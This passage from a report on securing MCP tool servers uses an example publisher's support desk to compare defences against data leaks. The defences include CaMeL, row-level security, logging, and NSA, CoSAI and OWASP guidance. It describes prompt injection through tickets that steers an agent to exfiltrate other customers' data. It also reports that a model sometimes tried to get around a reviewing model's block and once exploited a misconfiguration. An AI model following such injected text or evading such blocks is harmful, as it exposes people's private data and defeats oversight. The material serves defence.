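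OpenAI has tried to reduce the number of requests by letting the model decide when to ask. It gives the model a confirmation policy, which lists actions that need approval, such as purchases and certain messages. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra compares the results with and without the policy in simulated office work:

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
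|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

These tests rely on traps such as ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, so they don't measure injection directly. They suggest that a policy works better for purchases than for data leaks. With Astra, the policy made no meaningful difference to leaks. A likely reason is that a purchase is an obvious moment to stop and ask, while a leak can happen during a step that looks routine.

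A policy that lets the model decide when to ask for approval is also weak against injection, because hidden instructions may already have misled the model. For tools that send text outside the company, the host should therefore require approval regardless of what the model decides.

A second model can take the employee's place. In OpenAI's Codex, a feature called Auto-review uses another model to check certain commands that would run outside a restricted area and block those it judges unsafe. This avoids tiring the employee, but the working model may try to get around a refusal, so the refusal has to be binding, whoever issues it. When OpenAI tested what happens after a block, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command again. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a gap in a badly configured set-up. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a block.

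### Restricting what untrusted text can influence

The protections so far try to stop a model from following injected instructions, or to catch the result when it does. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich (2025), presents CaMeL, a design that assumes a model reading untrusted text will sometimes follow them. CaMeL limits what the model can do when that happens.

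CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code line by line. The planner model receives the user's request and the list of tools but never the contents of a ticket. The reader model receives the ticket but can't call any tools. The interpreter carries out the planner's plan and records where every piece of data came from.

Suppose a support employee types: "Tell the customer in ticket 4190 what our archive says about the subject they ask about." The planner turns this into a short program, simplified here:

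```python
ticket = read_ticket(4190)
topic = ask_reader(ticket, "What subject does the customer ask about?")
passages = search_archive(topic)
reply = ask_reader([ticket, passages], "Draft a short answer")
post_reply(4190, reply)
```

The interpreter fetches the ticket and stores it under the name `ticket`. The ticket contains the outsider's instructions to look up other customers' tickets. The planner has already finished the program and never reads these instructions, so they can't add a line to it. Only the reader reads them, and it can't call `read_ticket`.

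The outsider can still mislead the reader. The reader should return a subject such as "recycled cardboard", but the hidden text might make it return the title of the publisher's most expensive market report. The interpreter would then search for that report, and the program's last line would send passages from it to someone who hasn't paid, even though the employee had asked for every step.

CaMeL deals with this by attaching a label to each value. The label lists the value's sources and the people who may receive it. When the interpreter combines two values, the result keeps both sets of sources, and only people who may receive both values may receive the result:

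| Value | Where it came from | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| `4190` | The employee's request | Anyone |
| `ticket` | The outsider | Support staff, the outsider |
| `topic` | `ticket`, through the reader | Support staff, the outsider |
| `passages` | The archive, searched with `topic` | Support staff, subscribers |
| `reply` | `ticket` and `passages`, through the reader | Support staff, and the outsider only if he subscribes |

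Before it runs `post_reply`, the interpreter compares the recipient with the label on `reply`. Because the outsider is not a subscriber, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the employee. She now gets a question only when data is about to reach someone who may not be entitled to it, so she has a better reason to read each question. The same rule would protect a summary of ten customers' tickets. Only support staff may receive all ten, so the interpreter would not send the summary to any of the customers.

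Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging, with attacks hidden in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with what they call provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantee follows from the interpreter's rules, so it holds however an attacker words a ticket, but only if the interpreter has no bugs and the labels and policies are right. CaMeL also needed nearly three times as much text processing as an ordinary agent, which makes it slower and more expensive.

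The seven-point loss understates the difficulty for a support desk. CaMeL works best when the user's request already determines the steps. If the employee says "deal with the tickets", the steps depend on the tickets, which the planner isn't allowed to read. The publisher could prepare a few branches in advance, such as sending a copy of an invoice to the address on the customer's account. The ticket's contents could then determine which branch runs but couldn't add a new one. Any unforeseen request would have to go to a person.

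Someone also has to write the labels. In the example, the host needs a label restricting archive text to subscribers and a way to identify which customers subscribe. The data checks add little if a publisher labels everything "anyone", while labeling everything "staff only" means employees must approve every reply.

Two other problems remain. A malicious ticket could still make the reader produce a summary that wrongly lists an unpaid invoice as settled. A program can also reveal private data through its behaviour. If it opens a web page only when a customer's balance is overdue, the page's owner learns about the balance from the visit. ZombieAgent, the attack on ChatGPT's connectors, exploited a similar weakness.

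Microsoft has developed a related design called FIDES, which also tracks the flow of information and applies fixed rules. The same call with the same labels therefore always produces the same result, whereas changing a few words of the ticket can change a detector's estimate.

### Which parts of the system existing defences cover

A design like CaMeL has to be built into the host, which is one of the least protected parts of the system. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on attacks against MCP and divided the system into six layers. For each attack, they named a primary layer, the earliest point at which someone has both the information and the authority to prevent it, and a secondary layer that can limit the damage if the primary layer fails.

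Applied to the publisher, the layers look like this:

| Layer | Who controls it | Example of a protection |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI provider | Training to resist injection |
| Host | The chatbot's developer | Approval boxes, CaMeL |
| Client and SDK | The chatbot's developer and the SDK's maintainers | Pinned tool definitions |
| Server and tools | The publisher | Checks on arguments and on each customer's access |
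| Transport and network | The publisher and its hosting company | Encrypted connections |
| Registry and supply chain | Directory operators | Proof of who published a server |

When Rostamzadeh and colleagues placed existing academic and commercial defences on this map, they found that most concern tools and that the largest gaps are in the host, the transport layer and the supply chain. They conclude that many weaknesses in MCP come more from putting protection in the wrong place than from isolated programming errors.

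The map shows what defences are meant to cover but does not measure how well they work. Rostamzadeh and colleagues assigned attacks to layers by who controls what, without regard to how often the attacks occur or succeed. A layer with many detectors may look well covered and still fail against an attacker who adapts.

The most serious gap in protection against injected instructions is in the host. The publisher's server receives only the calls, and the model may be following the injected instructions. Only the host has access to the employee's request, the tools of every connected server and each call before it is sent, and can refuse a call by a fixed rule.

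### Can developers solve the problem in the model?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios run with Anthropic's own software. It also cites OpenAI's statement from the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The case for relying on the model is partly that models are improving quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut their rates by about two thirds from one model to the next, without asking users to write policies or give up tasks. A model can also detect problems that a label can't, such as a customer's request for "my March invoice" from an address that doesn't match the account, or an out-of-place mention of other customers in a complaint about a late delivery. If models became good enough at this, CaMeL's restrictions would mostly hinder users.

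But a result of zero in 129 scenarios would be consistent with a true rate of about 2%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try. They aren't, because they include only attacks that somebody has already thought of. iAfrica reports that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, warned in December that attackers are turning to long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. CaMeL separates commands from data, much as a parameterized query does, whereas a trained model still processes both together.

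Model training and fixed rules also fail differently. A well-trained model may resist malicious instructions in an outsider's first thousand tickets and follow those in the next, and the publisher can't predict which ticket will succeed. Fixed rules fail when someone omits one or writes it incorrectly, and testers can look for these mistakes before an attacker finds them. Fixed rules are therefore preferable where a chatbot has access to private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out, because one successful attack there can expose many customers. They don't protect an employee who reads a summary falsified by a ticket, because they can't identify untrue statements. She has to rely on the model or read the ticket herself.

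## What site owners and organisations can do

Although the publisher can't build fixed rules into its subscribers' chatbots, it decides which data its own servers can reach, how much each call returns, what the logs record and which chatbots its employees use. Most published advice concerns these decisions. The main guidance comes from the NSA, an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security.

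### The NSA's diagnosis and recommendations

In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA compares MCP to early web protocols. Companies adopted MCP faster than its security developed, and the specification leaves many security decisions to programmers. A server may therefore process data without access control, or check who its users are without distinguishing those who may read records from those who may change them. After a user approves a server, it can later reach new data without a new consent request. Many servers keep minimal logs or none.

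The NSA also warns that chatbots behave inconsistently. One may connect a question about travel with an earlier email about a holiday, while another treats it as a new request. An attacker who can influence the earlier conversation may be able to exploit this.

The NSA says MCP reverses the usual pattern in which clients request data from servers. This is true of sampling, where a server requests text from the host's model, but in an ordinary archive search the client still sends the request. The NSA's warnings about stolen session IDs apply mainly to older software, because the July version of MCP removed protocol sessions.

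The NSA makes nine recommendations:

- Choose MCP projects that someone still maintains.
- Separate data and tools into zones with different levels of trust.
- Check every argument against its expected form, range and context.
- Run each tool with few permissions, isolated from the rest of the system.
- Sign messages and give them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter or replay them.
- Treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step.
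- Log every call.
- Track vulnerabilities and install patches.
- Scan the network for open or unknown servers.

The advice on signing is the hardest for the publisher to follow because MCP doesn't define such signatures, so a subscriber's chatbot won't produce them. Signing would work only where the publisher controls both the client and the server.

CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), to which employees of Anthropic, Google and IBM contributed, lists 34 threats. It classes 19 as conventional security problems, eight as known problems that take a different form with MCP, and seven as specific to MCP. Most of the remedies are also ordinary database and network security, applied to a caller that may be following instructions from a third party.

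OWASP maintains a list of the ten main MCP risks, which is still in beta. It has also published *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development*, which Cyber Compliance Watch dates to February 2026. The compliance company Bastion summarises and criticises this guide in *OWASP MCP Security Guide*.

### Deciding which data to expose

A leak can't include data that the server can't fetch, so the publisher should decide what data each task requires before building a tool. An employee who wants a summary of the week's complaints needs the messages, but not the invoices or email addresses. She rarely needs tickets closed three years ago.

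Withholding a field from the chatbot doesn't remove the same information from free text. Customers type phone numbers and addresses into their messages, and a program that masks these details will miss some. The publisher can reduce this problem by asking for such details in separate boxes on the contact form and not giving the chatbot access to those boxes.

Without access to billing data, the chatbot can't detect that a customer was charged twice, and employees who handle billing questions have to open the support desk's own software to see an invoice. If half of all tickets concern billing, the publisher may decide to expose invoice amounts but not addresses.

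### Separate servers for public and private data

The publisher's single server offers its tools to very different people. Three servers would suit them better:

| Server | Who can use it | What its database account can read |
|---|---|---|
| News | Anyone | Published articles |
| Archive | Subscribers who have logged in | Market reports |
| Tickets | Support staff, from the company's network | Current tickets, without invoices |

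If a programmer later breaks the login on the news server, a stranger gets only articles that were already public. The separation depends on the database accounts. If three servers at different addresses share one powerful account, a flaw in any of them can expose everything.

Separate servers also let people connect only the ones they need. Anna, the subscriber, needs only the archive server, which has no tool for sending anything. A support employee can connect the ticket server alone when she is sorting complaints. But when a customer asks about a market report, she needs both servers, and the model can copy paid text into a reply.

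### Permissions enforced in the database

The earlier remedy for ticket 4182 added the customer's number to the query, so that Anna's chatbot could open only her own tickets. This works as long as every programmer remembers it in every query. Row-level security moves the rule into the database. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, it looks like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

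CREATE POLICY own_tickets ON tickets FOR SELECT
USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::integer);
```

For each request, the server takes the customer's number from the verified token and stores it in `app.customer_id`. The database then applies the condition to every query on the table, even if the programmer forgot to include it. If the server doesn't set a number, the query fails instead of returning tickets. A similar policy on the archive can require an active subscription.

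Servers reuse database connections, so the setting that holds the customer's number must last for only one transaction. Otherwise the next request might run with the previous customer's number. A table's owner and the database's administrators are normally exempt from the table's policies, so the server must not log in as either. The Supabase demonstration used such an exempt account.

Row-level security is weaker against SQL injection, because an attacker who can run arbitrary commands can also change `app.customer_id`. CoSAI recommends tools that run one prepared query, which limit what an attacker can do, over tools that accept any SQL statement. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) also advises limiting an agent with database access to the records it needs.

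These measures do little to restrict support staff, because their job is to read other people's tickets. The publisher could let each employee read only the tickets assigned to her, but she could then no longer search for earlier complaints about the same fault.

### Read-only access and fewer fields

The archive server never needs to change a report, so its database account should have read-only access. The account can also be limited to a view, which is a stored query that presents selected columns as if they were a table. A view of the tickets might contain the ticket number, date, product and message. Even a badly written tool can't return an email address that the view doesn't contain. According to Bastion, OWASP's server guide also recommends giving the model only the fields it needs.

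Replies are harder to secure because `post_reply` needs write access. The publisher could replace it with a `draft_reply` tool that saves a draft in the support desk's software. An employee opens the draft beside the customer's ticket and sends it herself. The chatbot then cannot send text to an outsider through the publisher's server, even if a ticket contains instructions to do so.

Requiring an employee to send each reply the chatbot drafts adds a few seconds per reply and prevents the chatbot from clearing a queue overnight. An employee in a hurry may also send a draft without reading it. This arrangement still has an advantage over a confirmation box in the chatbot, because it doesn't depend on the host's settings and the employee is always shown the full text and the recipient.

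### Limits on volume

A subscriber may read any report in the archive, but her subscription doesn't entitle her to copy all of it. Copying twenty years of reports from the website by hand would take weeks, but a chatbot can do much of the work in an afternoon.

Suppose the archive has 40,000 passages and each search returns 20. If no results overlapped, 2,000 searches would return the whole archive. That would take about 67 minutes at one search every two seconds, or 20 days with a limit of 100 searches a day. A limit of 300 different passages a day would extend it to more than four months and still let subscribers reread passages they have already seen.

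The publisher should therefore count how much data it returns as well as the number of calls. It can use its logs to set a limit somewhat above what its heaviest ordinary users need, and let subscribers request more for large projects. Someone with several accounts can still copy faster, so it is also useful to have a warning when an account works steadily through every subject.

CoSAI, the NSA and OWASP discuss usage limits mainly as protection against overload and unexpected costs. OWASP's guide recommends quotas per session, but the July version of MCP has no protocol sessions, and someone copying the data could start a new session anyway. Limits should therefore apply to the account named in the verified token. Errico and colleagues add that limiting requests may not prevent abuse when a single request sets off actions in several services.

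Limits on tool calls do little against a ticket that contains injected instructions. The complaint used to steal nine customers' details requires ten calls to `read_ticket`, and any limit low enough to stop it would also stop an employee from summarising her morning's work.

### Filtering outbound connections

The publisher's servers need to contact only a few outside systems, such as the login service and the helpdesk company's API. The NSA recommends sending outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits named addresses and methods, or through data loss prevention software, which searches it for sensitive content. If a tool's code has an SSRF flaw, the proxy can block the forged request. It can also stop a malicious program on the server from sending stolen files to an unknown address.

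But a filter can't stop data from leaving through a permitted connection. The `postmark-mcp` package added a hidden recipient to emails that users were already sending through Postmark, so a filter that allowed connections to Postmark would have let them pass. A reply to an outsider's ticket goes to the helpdesk, which the publisher's filter also allows. The publisher's filter also can't control requests from an AI provider's computers, such as those in the ShadowLeak attack.

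A tool that opens links in customers' tickets can't work if it is limited to a short list of sites. The publisher can run it on a separate machine that has no credentials and can't reach the internal network, or do without the tool.

### Isolating tools

Isolation limits what an attacker can reach after exploiting a flaw in a tool. The NSA recommends using operating system features, such as AppArmor on Linux and AppContainers on Windows, to restrict the files and network connections available to each tool. An attacker who exploited a command injection flaw in `search_archive` would then get the archive account's access, but not the ticket server's files.

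Many operators run MCP servers in containers. CoSAI warns against relying on a container as a strong security boundary and suggests adding a stronger sandbox, such as gVisor or Kata Containers. It also recommends trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that even the machine's operator can't easily read. One of the four leaders of the CoSAI group that produced the paper works for Intel, which makes such processors.

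CoSAI acknowledges that these environments don't protect against vulnerabilities in the code they run. The environments would not have prevented most of the leaks described so far, so the publisher has more urgent things to spend money on.

### Logging each call

After the Asana incident, customers had to search their own logs and chatbot conversations for data that wasn't theirs. A more detailed log lets the owner of a server work out who received what. An entry might look like this:

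```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-03T09:14:22Z",
  "user": "employee-17",
  "client": "support-chatbot",
  "tool": "read_ticket",
  "arguments": { "ticket": 4190 },
  "records_returned": [4190],
  "result_hash": "9f2c...",
  "outcome": "allowed"
}
```

Logs can record the user's identity, taken from the verified token, and a hash of the text the server returned. The NSA recommends including the hash where feasible. It lets an investigator check whether the server returned a particular text, without the log storing another copy of it. Logs can leak too, and OWASP lists access tokens left in them among its main risks.

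CoSAI also wants a record of the prompt that led to each call. The publisher can collect prompts from its employees' chatbots if the host supports this, but not from its subscribers'. Without the prompt, the calls used to steal a set of tickets look like normal work. Errico and colleagues make the same point about attacks that resemble legitimate use.

### Finding unknown servers and installing patches

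An employee can start an MCP server for an experiment and forget about it. The NSA recommends scanning the company's network regularly and comparing the results, because servers may change ports. The scan should look for servers without a login, outdated versions, unapproved installations and unexpected internet connections.

A local server that exchanges messages directly with its host has no network address, so a network scan won't find it. To find these servers, an organisation also has to check the chatbot configurations on employees' computers. CoSAI recommends keeping an inventory that lists each server's version, owner and purpose, so that someone is responsible for updating or removing it.

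The inventory should include the software used with the servers. CoSAI reports that a flaw in AI Engine, a WordPress plugin, affected over 100,000 sites and let users gain extra privileges through MCP. Errico and colleagues cite `mcp-remote`, a package with more than 437,000 downloads, which could let a malicious server run code on the machine that connected to it. MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, also had a flaw that allowed remote code execution.

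### Where the guidance differs

The three organisations agree on least privilege, input checks and logging. They differ on several practical questions. The last column follows Bastion's summary of the OWASP guide:

| Question | NSA | CoSAI | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where should a server with private data run? | Locally, where possible | With the service's own provider, for shared services | Either, with different precautions |
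| Should traffic pass through a gateway? | With caution | Yes, for logging and similar functions | Yes, to enforce policies |
| What should developers sign? | Messages | Mainly server code | Tool definitions and dependencies |
| How should risky actions get approval? | No separate recommendation | Locked host settings or a question from the server | Human approval |

The NSA and CoSAI disagree about server location partly because they address different situations. The NSA has in mind an organisation that processes its own sensitive data, while CoSAI is advising customers of a service such as GitHub, who would otherwise have to trust a third party's server. The publisher can keep its ticket server inside the company, but its subscribers need a remote archive server.

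The server-side question that CoSAI describes relies on elicitation, a feature that lets a server ask the user something through the host. The publisher could use it to ask for confirmation of a reply even if an employee has switched off the chatbot's own confirmation boxes. This works only if the host supports elicitation and shows the question accurately.

Bastion criticises the OWASP guide for not specifying which actions need approval, and proposes requiring approval for deletions, external messages and access to sensitive data. It also says the guide offers little help with servers run by other companies. OWASP's separate *CheatSheet* (2025) covers those servers.

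### What a gateway can and cannot see

A gateway is a program that passes messages between clients and servers. An employer can require all its employees' chatbots to use one. The gateway can then enforce a login, block unapproved tools, detect changed tool definitions and keep a single log covering all servers. This saves each server's developer from building the same controls.

A monitor placed between the chatbot and its tools can read each tool's name, arguments and result. It normally doesn't have access to the employee's request, so it can't determine whether the employee or text in a support ticket prompted a reply. It could detect an email address from another customer's ticket in a reply, but a model that rewords or encodes the data may get past this check. According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), firewalls can't inspect the intent behind a message, and a model's safety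 filters can't detect what a tool call does afterwards.

A gateway also misses connections that don't pass through it, including those to most local servers and those a host makes to load images while displaying an answer. It can't check whether the server behind it runs a safe database query. Microsoft's security toolkit includes a gateway, but Microsoft itself rates the toolkit's coverage of prompt injection and unknown servers, two risks on the OWASP list, as only partial.

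The NSA describes security proxies for MCP as limited and still maturing, and advises particular caution with sensitive data. A gateway that stores tokens for many services is a valuable target, and one mistake in its permission checks can affect all of those services. The publisher should keep permission checks in its own servers and database even if it adds a gateway.

### After the data reach the AI provider

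The publisher's controls end when a passage enters someone else's context window. The AI provider then decides, within its terms and the law, how long to keep the conversation, who can read its logs and whether to use the text for training. If the chatbot has a memory feature, it may save a detail from a ticket and bring it into a later conversation where other servers are connected. OWASP lists this kind of sharing between tasks as a risk.

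The publisher can choose which provider its own employees use and agree terms with that provider. The contract should cover how long the provider keeps conversations and logs, whether deletion includes backups, whether memory can be switched off, and whether the provider may train on tool results. The publisher should also ask specifically about connected data, because an answer about "conversations" may not cover files or search results.

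Subscribers choose their own chatbots, and the publisher usually has no contract with those providers. The publisher can set its authorization server to accept only chatbots whose terms it has reviewed. But one chatbot may have different terms for personal and business accounts, and Anna's token doesn't normally show which kind she has. The publisher can set conditions in its subscription agreement, though it can't easily check whether she follows them.

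Data is harder to delete once a chatbot has read it. If a customer asks the publisher to erase her ticket, the publisher can remove it from its database. The log may show which employee's chatbot opened the ticket and when, so the employee can delete that conversation. The publisher has to rely on the chatbot provider to delete any remaining copies.

### The controls applied to the five leak routes

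The table assumes that the publisher has set up the three servers and the controls described above. "Reduces" means that a leak becomes less likely or exposes less:

| Leak route | Less data | Separate servers | Database permissions | Read-only access, few fields | Volume limits | Outbound filter | Isolation | Scans and patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check on who is asking | Reduces | Reduces | Stops | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | No effect | Reduces |
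| Flaw in tool code | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Weak authorization | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | No effect | Reduces |
| Hidden instructions | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Malicious or altered server | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | No effect | Reduces, for staff |

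Database permissions stop an anonymous caller because a request without a verified identity matches no private records. They also stop Anna's chatbot from opening ticket 4182, but they don't stop a thief who uses a stolen employee token. They don't prevent the leaks in the last two rows of the table because the user is allowed to see the data that leaks.

Logging can help the publisher stop a leak sooner, if someone reads the alerts, and the publisher can use the logs to work out whom to notify. It isn't in the table because it doesn't prevent leaks.

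### Measurement and expert judgment

The need for some of these measures is well documented. Scans have found open servers with real customer records, and VIPER-MCP demonstrated flaws in tool code with working attacks. There is much less evidence of how far each control reduces leaks in practice. The NSA and CoSAI support their advice with incidents and technical reasoning, not with comparisons between organisations that follow it and those that don't.

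Some controls hardly need such a comparison because the publisher can test them directly. It can log in with its read-only account, try to change a report and check that the database blocks the change. It can test row-level security with two customers' accounts. The value of a gateway, a stronger sandbox or a particular volume limit is harder to establish because it depends on what attackers do and how employees respond, so advice on these still rests on expert judgment.

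Figures on adoption are patchy. The surveys described earlier counted servers with OAuth. Bastion says that 48% of popular servers recommend keeping credentials in plain configuration files or environment variables, which OWASP advises against, but Bastion gives no sample size and sells compliance services. None of these figures measures how many organisations restrict database accounts or review their logs.

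The loss of usefulness is equally uncertain. Errico and colleagues cite reports of 50–70% time savings on routine tasks after organisations adopted MCP, but do not report how much of that saving remains once a company removes fields, separates servers and requires a person to send each reply. The publisher can measure this by giving one group of employees the restricted tools for a month and recording how often they have to return to the old software.
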